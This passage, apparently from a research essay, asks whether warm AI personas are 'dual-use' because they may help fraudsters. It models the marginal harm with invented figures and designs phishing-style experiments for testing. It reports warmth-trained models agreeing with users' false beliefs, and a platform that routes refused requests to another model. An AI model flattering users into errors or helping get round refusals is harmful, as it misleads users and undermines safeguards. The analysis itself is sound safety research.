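Supporters of the dual-use label can reply that in biology, an available alternative doesn't excuse a developer from taking precautions. Anthropic describes a platform for life scientists whose developers built a way to send requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them. Anthropic still blocks dangerous biological requests. In another of its cases, a researcher working on bird flu could use only Anthropic's weakest class of models for the work, and the company judged that they provided mainly clerical help. Blocking was worthwhile in that case because the weaker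 models were a much worse substitute.

That reply works for biology, but courtesy is different. Making the best model less courteous would do little to stop a fraudster, who could get a polite email nearly as good from a much weaker model, or from the best model by adding "make it friendlier" to the request.

Courtesy also has large lawful benefits. The complaints to financial companies suggest that a clear, professional style can help ordinary people get their money back, and a tactful draft can help somebody refuse a colleague without giving offence. Grinbaum and Adomaitis warn that the "sterilization of language" in language models, meaning the exclusion of anything toxic, could make people's own writing more banal. A rule that kept assistants cold to stop fraudsters from using their warmth would have a similar drawback.

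The most basic objection is that the dual-use label fits every good writer and so can't guide any decision. The Impact Ethics post partly supports this, saying that dual use "does not tell us what to prohibit or permit" and calling for responses in proportion to the risk. It also warns that people misuse the term, sometimes to accuse researchers and sometimes to justify broad restrictions without careful analysis.

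A supporter could answer that the label is meant to start an inquiry, and that a review is much less burdensome than a ban. This seems right, but a review needs something definite to look for. Biologists had a list of agents and experiments, yet Grinbaum and Adomaitis report that official guidance had little lasting effect on science, partly because it asked researchers to consider scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible". A committee deciding whether a persona was so pleasant that it was dangerous would have even less to guide it.

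Restricting access wouldn't work either. Anthropic concludes that it can't reliably identify users' intentions in highly technical dual-use areas, and that it can safely offer advanced biological capabilities only through programmes for trusted users. That may be reasonable for virologists, but it would be absurd to make people prove their identity before a model will write a friendly email.

### Estimating the marginal effect

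The arguments about reach and substitutes both depend on the marginal effect. Counted in victims, it is

$$M = N \times (p_{\text{default}} - p_{\text{substitute}})$$

where *N* is the number of deceptive messages that users send with the model's help, and each *p* is the share of messages that succeed. The substitute is whatever fraudsters would send if the model wrote neutrally by default. Some would ask for courtesy, add it themselves or switch models, while others would send the neutral draft. If a share *s* of the messages would end up equally courteous anyway, then

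$$M = N \times (1 - s) \times (p_{\text{default}} - p_{\text{neutral}})$$

Suppose that fraudsters send 10 million messages a year with one model's help, and that 0.12% succeed with its courteous default. All the numbers in this example are invented. The messages claim 12,000 victims, but the number due to the default could be very different:

| Success rate if neutral | Share that would be courteous anyway | Success rate of the substitute | Victims due to the default |
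|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10% | 0% | 0.100% | 2,000 |
| 0.10% | 90% | 0.118% | 200 |
| 0.10% | 99% | 0.1198% | 20 |
| 0.12% | Any | 0.120% | 0 |
| 0.13% | 0% | 0.130% | −1,000 |

In the last row courtesy makes recipients suspicious, so the default *protects* 1,000 people.

The difference between the two success rates determines whether the persona does any harm, and the number of messages only scales the result. If fraudsters sent 100 million messages instead of 10 million, every figure in the last column would be multiplied by ten, but neither the zero nor the negative number would become positive. So a model's enormous reach isn't enough on its own to justify the label.

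The difference is also the input we know least about. The results for generic emails in the German university experiment are compatible with an advantage for either the blunt or the courteous version, and the experiment measured clicks rather than losses. Nobody has measured what share of fraudsters would restore a courteous tone if the default were neutral.

Tone and substitution probably both matter more in romance-baiting. Suppose that scammers hold 10,000 long conversations, and that 3% of targets pay if the messages are warm and 2% if they are neutral. These numbers are also invented, and the effect of tone is 50 times as large as in the first example. Without substitution, the model's default warmth would account for 100 victims. If scammers would have obtained the same warmth anyway in 99% of conversations, it would account for one. Gressel's team found scam workers and managers already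 asking for affectionate tones, so a high rate of substitution is plausible here. Scammers are likely to ask for warmth most often in the frauds where it helps most.

A developer also has to weigh the harm against the benefit to honest users. In the first example, suppose users send 990 million honest messages as well as the 10 million fraudulent ones. Suppose also that each victim loses $5,000 and that 90% of the fraudulent messages would be courteous anyway. The default then causes $1 million in losses, or about a tenth of a cent per honest message. If courtesy is worth more than that to the average honest user or their reader, the default does more good than harm. Doubling the model's use would double both the harm and the benefit, so the comparison would not change.

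There are two good replies to this calculation. First, adding up the money hides the fact that the benefits go to willing users while the losses fall on a few people who never agreed to take the risk. We might therefore require the benefits to be many times larger than the losses. Second, honest users can ask for courtesy too. If a fraudster can easily restore the tone, a neutral default inconveniences honest users very little, and it would be inconsistent to consider that fraudsters can ask for the tone but ignore that honest users can as well.

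This second reply weakens the case for a courteous default but probably doesn't reverse it. A fraudster whose income depends on getting an answer has a strong reason to request whatever tone works best, while someone writing to a landlord about a broken boiler may just send the first draft. A colder default would therefore tend to change honest messages more than fraudulent ones.

On present evidence, choosing a persona isn't a dual-use decision in the strong sense, at least for fraud. Misuse of the model is foreseeable and serious, but nobody has shown that the persona adds much to it. This could change if a good measurement showed that courteous drafts deceive noticeably more people and that most fraudsters accept whatever draft they get. The same formula would then give a developer a reason to act.

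### Warmth is more than a surface

A better-supported reason for developers to review a persona before release is that making a model warmer can change what it says as well as how it says it. The evidence comes from the warmth-training experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, who tested their five models on medicine, general knowledge, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories, and evaluated over 400,000 answers.

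The original models got between 4% and 35% of the questions wrong, depending on the model and the test. The warm versions did worse on every test:

| Type of question | Increase in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| General knowledge | 4.9 |

The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, presumably for the worst-affected conditions, because the averages are smaller. The average relative increase in error rates is still large, at about 60%.

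The gap widened when users seemed vulnerable. When a question came with an expression of sadness, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 points higher than the originals', compared with 5.2 points higher when the user expressed admiration or deference towards the model. The warm models were also more likely to agree with false beliefs. *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026) gives the example of a user who thinks Hitler escaped to Argentina. The original model said no and explained that he had killed himself in Berlin, while the warm one invited the user to "dive into this intriguing piece of history together" and suggested that declassified documents supported the story.

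Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The training hadn't damaged the models in general, since they did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm answers were shorter (an average of 734 characters, compared with 877), but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

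The most informative check was to train three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. If changing the style in any way made a model less accurate, the cold versions should have become less accurate too. Instead, their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The researchers acknowledge that the warm and cold answers may have differed in ways besides warmth, but the contrast is good evidence that warmth, or something closely tied to it, caused the errors.

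Instructing a model to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect on accuracy. This slightly complicates the argument about substitutes, because warmth on request may differ from trained warmth. We don't know whether the recipient of a letter would notice any difference.

Developers should treat a model's personality as a choice that can affect safety. Warmth training left refusals of harmful requests almost unchanged, so a developer who tested only those would have found nothing wrong. Rocher and colleagues note that current safety standards concentrate on capabilities and high-risk uses, and might overlook changes of personality that seem harmless. Outsiders can't easily fill this gap, because the way companies craft their models' characters is "largely undocumented", according to Ibrahim and colleagues. A sensible review would at least test how accurately a model with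 a new persona answers users who are upset or mistaken.

However, this is a reason to review personas for side effects. It doesn't make them dual-use, because nobody in the experiment misused anything. The errors occurred in ordinary conversations with people who wanted true answers, much as a medicine can cause side effects in patients who take it as directed.

The experiment also measured harm to users, not recipients, and none of the models wrote a message for a user to send to someone else. In the preprint, Ibrahim and colleagues warned that bad actors could use empathetic systems to exploit vulnerable people, but they didn't test this, and the discussion in the *Nature* version omits the warning. A fraudster supplies the falsehoods himself, so he gains little from a model that gets medical questions wrong. If these errors reach recipients at all, it is more likely to be by accident,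 as when an honest user with a mistaken belief about a medicine asks a warm model to help write to a sick relative.

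## What could developers do, and how could they test it?

Some of the rules developers publish for their models' behavior protect third parties. These mostly cover whether a model should help with a harmful message, rather than how warm or courteous the message should be.

### Rules for the models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from Claude, and Anthropic uses it in training. Under it, Claude should meet a high standard of honesty and not manipulate people. But the honesty standard covers Claude's own sincere assertions, and a letter Claude writes for a user is the user's assertion. Whether Claude should write a deceptive letter therefore depends on the constitution's guidance about avoiding harm.

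The constitution also asks Claude to be considerate towards people it isn't working for, such as the other side in a negotiation. A model that applied this rule only to its tone could end up writing a more gracious letter for a fraudster to send to a victim, when real consideration would mean refusing to write it.

OpenAI recently changed its rules on style. Its post *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026) presents a version of the Model Spec organised around five values. One is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of "those affected", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). That phrase could cover the recipient of an email as well as the user.

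The update also removed most of the detailed style guidance and added a default on following social norms. The release note, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, mentions no rule about the manner of text that users send to others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. A friendly message with an unclear purpose is one such case.

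In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) promised not to allow the use of its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation. This seems to cover romance-baiting operations, whatever the tone of their messages.

But written rules don't guarantee behaviour. OpenAI calls the Model Spec a target and doesn't claim that its models fully meet it yet. *SpecEval* (2025) points to significant gaps between developers' specifications and their models' behaviour, including the overly flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025. A new rule about ghostwritten text would therefore need testing too.

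### Rules on manipulation

Companies also have separate frameworks for the most dangerous capabilities. These frameworks differ in how they treat manipulation, and none of the versions described here requires testing ghostwritten text.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, goes furthest. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess four risks from their most capable models, including "harmful manipulation". The code describes this as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. Mass fraud could fit that description, but political propaganda fits it better. The code leaves developers considerable freedom to choose their tests.

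The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets a threshold for models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations and cause severe harm at scale. The threshold refers to people's interactions with the model. Someone who chats with an automated dating persona is interacting with a model, but someone who receives an email ghostwritten by a model is not, at least in the usual sense.

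OpenAI's Preparedness Framework originally tracked persuasion as one of its main risks. The April 2025 version dropped persuasion, which OpenAI said it would handle through the Model Spec, its usage policies and investigations of misuse.

Before that change, OpenAI had run tests that came fairly close to ghostwriting. When it evaluated its o1 model in 2024, people compared the model's arguments with human replies from an online debating forum. In another test, one model played a con artist and tried to get a second model to send it money. These tests measure how well a model persuades when told to, but not whether it writes more persuasively than the user requested.

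### Options and their costs

A developer worried that an assistant's warmth carries over into the text it ghostwrites could make that text plainer by default. The assistant would stay warm towards its user but write clearly and neutrally to other people, unless the user or the occasion called for something else. This is probably feasible, since models can take on different styles in different roles.

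OpenAI's system of instructions shows how such a default might work. In it, a "guideline" is an instruction that context alone can override. For example, a request to speak like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing. Similarly, a request for a condolence letter could override a guideline to write plainly, so a grieving reader would still get a kind letter.

But a request for a message to a new girlfriend would override the plain default too. The default would therefore do little against romance-baiting, where warmth is most likely to matter, and would mainly affect routine emails, where the evidence suggests that tone has a small effect. It would also have a downside for honest users. Someone who asks for a reminder about an unpaid invoice might send a blunter message than they intended and annoy a good customer.

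Developers could have the assistant match each user's own style, which many honest users might prefer. Drafts would then be as brusque or affectionate as the user, whether the user is a fraudster or a friend of the recipient. But the assistant would need samples of the user's writing, which raises privacy concerns. Even with samples, models have only partly succeeded at imitating people. Matching may not suit users who want help because they write poorly in the recipient's language. And a model that became very good at matching samples would be more useful for impersonation, so this option could make that kind of fraud worse.

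Developers could instead focus on the purpose of a request, which would leave honest letters alone and apply to cold frauds as well as warm ones. But the model often has too little information to identify the purpose. OpenAI acknowledges that when another company builds an application on its models, the model can't detect whether a separate user exists or what that user does with its output. A stricter model would refuse more fraudulent requests, but it would also refuse more novelists, charity fundraisers and people asking relatives for a loan.

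Monitoring accounts gives a developer more evidence than checking single messages, because thousands of similar conversations under different names are suspicious even if each friendly message is unremarkable. The scale of the dating-app studio's operation and its claim that the profiles were human were much more suspicious than its instructions.

The main drawbacks of monitoring are lost privacy and false accusations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 accounts in a million belong to fraudsters, and that a monitoring system catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one honest account in a thousand. It would flag about 1,090 accounts, of which only about 8% would be fraudulent. A person should review the flagged accounts before the company closes any, so employees would read some honest users' private messages. Monitoring also can't detect fraudsters who run an open model on their own computers.

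A label saying that AI helped write a message would give recipients information they currently lack. But in the experiment with the fictional friend John, such a label made an apology useless as evidence of warmth. Honest users would lose that evidence every time, while a fraudster could delete a visible label before sending the message. The label also wouldn't show whether the message was true. Disclosure makes more sense for automated accounts on dating apps, where users need to know that no human is present.

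The broadest option is to make the persona less warm everywhere. This may spare users mistakes like those Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models made, but it would do little to prevent fraud because users can often restore the warmth. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* from January 2026 mention a setting that lets ChatGPT users adjust its warmth directly.

Developers also change personas for other reasons, and those changes offer an easy way to study whether a persona carries over into the text a model writes for users. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT to be more concise and less flattering for people on its free and cheapest plans, according to Releasebot. OpenAI could give the old and new versions the same letter-writing tasks and compare the drafts. If the drafts didn't change, that would be some evidence that a developer can reduce flattery in chat without affecting ghostwritten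 text.

### An experiment that isolates the persona

Comparing two commercial models can't show what a persona does, because the models differ in many other ways. Researchers would need versions of one model that differ only in the manner they learned. They could proceed in four steps:

1. Take one model and train three versions on the same conversations, rewritten in a warm, neutral or cold style. Check that the versions remain about equally capable and refuse harmful requests about equally often.
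2. Give each version the same writing tasks. Each task specifies the sender, the recipient, the purpose and the facts, but not the style.
3. Have people who don't know which version wrote a draft rate its warmth, politeness, reassurance and deference. Have others check whether the drafts contain the same facts.
4. Send the drafts to randomly chosen employees in a security-awareness exercise, and compare the click rates.

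The neutral version is important because any extra training might change a model's writing. If researchers compared the warm version only with the original, they couldn't separate the effect of warmth from the effect of the extra training.

The third step tests carry-over without sending the drafts to anyone. About 390 drafts from each version would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in average ratings. If the ratings hardly differed, the persona would have little carry-over to study, and the researchers could skip the exercise.

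A warm model might add a reassuring promise that the user never supplied, so the facts in the drafts being compared would no longer match. Excluding such drafts would make the comparison of tone cleaner, but it would also leave out part of the persona's effect. The researchers should therefore analyse the results twice, using all the drafts to measure the persona's total effect and only those with matching facts to get a better estimate of the effect of tone.

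A fourth group would help measure the marginal effect. Its members would receive drafts that the neutral version wrote after a user asked for a friendlier tone. If these drafts did as well as the warm version's, a fraudster could replace the trained persona with a short request. The experiment still wouldn't show how many fraudsters would bother to make that request.

The exercise would need approval from an ethics committee and from the organisations taking part. Employees should know that their employer runs such exercises, even if they don't know when the next one is. The linked page should collect no passwords, managers shouldn't learn who clicked, and everyone should receive an explanation afterwards.

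### How many people would it need?

Few people click on a generic phishing email, so a test of tone has to be large. In the German university experiment, the overall click rate for generic emails was 3.9%. Suppose we want to detect a rise to 4.9%, which is one percentage point, or about a quarter more clicks. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

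Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two click rates. The first *z* is 1.96, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when tone has no effect. The second is 0.84, which gives the experiment 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. With these numbers,

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.0375+0.0466)}{0.01^2} \approx 6{,}600$$

The difference between the rates is squared in the denominator, so halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of people:

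| Click rates to distinguish | People in each group |
|---|---|
| 3.9% and 5.9% | 1,800 |
| 3.9% and 4.9% | 6,600 |
| 3.9% and 4.4% | 25,000 |
| 3.9% and 4.0% | 600,000 |

Comparing the warm and neutral versions would take about 13,200 people, and adding the cold version would bring the total to 19,800. Comparing every pair of versions would also require a stricter standard of evidence, because making three comparisons raises the chance of a false positive. Dividing the 5% significance threshold by three increases the requirement to about 8,800 people per group, or 26,400 in all. The German experiment had 7,741 participants, so several organisations would have to take part.

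These figures assume that each person's response is independent of the others'. But people who receive the same draft share its particular strengths and weaknesses. If each draft goes to *m* people, and a fraction *ρ* of the variation in clicking comes from differences between drafts, the required number grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With 110 people per draft and an invented *ρ* of 0.01, the factor is 2.09. Each group would then need about 13,800 people and about 125 different drafts. Sending one warm email and one neutral email to thousands of people would be much easier, but it would mostly test those two emails.

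### What a null result leaves possible

If an experiment finds no statistically significant difference between the warm and neutral versions, warmth may still have an effect, because a small experiment can easily miss one that matters. The researchers should also report the largest effect compatible with their data, which is the upper end of the confidence interval.

Suppose that exactly 4% of people click in both groups. The result looks the same whatever the size of the experiment, but what it rules out is very different:

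| People in each group | Largest plausible increase from warmth (percentage points) | Extra clicks per million emails |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.4 | 24,000 |
| 6,600 | 0.67 | 6,700 |
| 295,000 | 0.1 | 1,000 |

With 500 people in each group, warmth could still be increasing clicks by 60%, so a developer would be wrong to cite that experiment as proof of safety. With 6,600 in each group, the largest plausible increase is about 17%. That is much more reassuring, but an increase of that size could still matter at the scale of commercial fraud.

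The researchers should therefore decide beforehand how large an effect would justify changing the persona. If the upper limit falls below that threshold, they have good evidence that any effect is too small to act on. If it doesn't, the experiment is inconclusive, even though the difference wasn't significant.

Substitution lowers the limit further. If 90% of fraudulent emails would be equally warm anyway, the 6,700 extra clicks fall to 670. If one click in 50 leads to a loss, that is about 13 victims per million emails. Both rates are invented, and a developer would need real estimates to set a sensible threshold.

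A report of a null result should also include the ratings of manner. If readers judged the warm and neutral drafts to be almost equally warm, similar click rates would show that the persona didn't carry over much into the drafts, but would be very little evidence about whether warmth influences recipients.

### Longer conversations

The email experiment wouldn't show whether warmth helps with romance-baiting. To test that, researchers could repeat Gressel and colleagues' week of texting with warm and neutral versions of one model, giving both the same agenda and the same harmless app to recommend. In the original experiment, 46% of participants installed the model's app. Distinguishing that rate from 36% would take about 380 people per version, compared with the 22 who finished the original. This is feasible because software could run all the conversations. However, participants would again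 have to believe they were texting a person, and an ethics committee might reasonably object to deceiving so many.

The main analysis should count everyone who started the experiment, including those who dropped out. If warmth works mainly by keeping people in the conversation, more participants will leave the neutral version early, and those who stay in it may be unusually trusting. Comparing only the people who finish could then hide the effect the experiment was meant to find.
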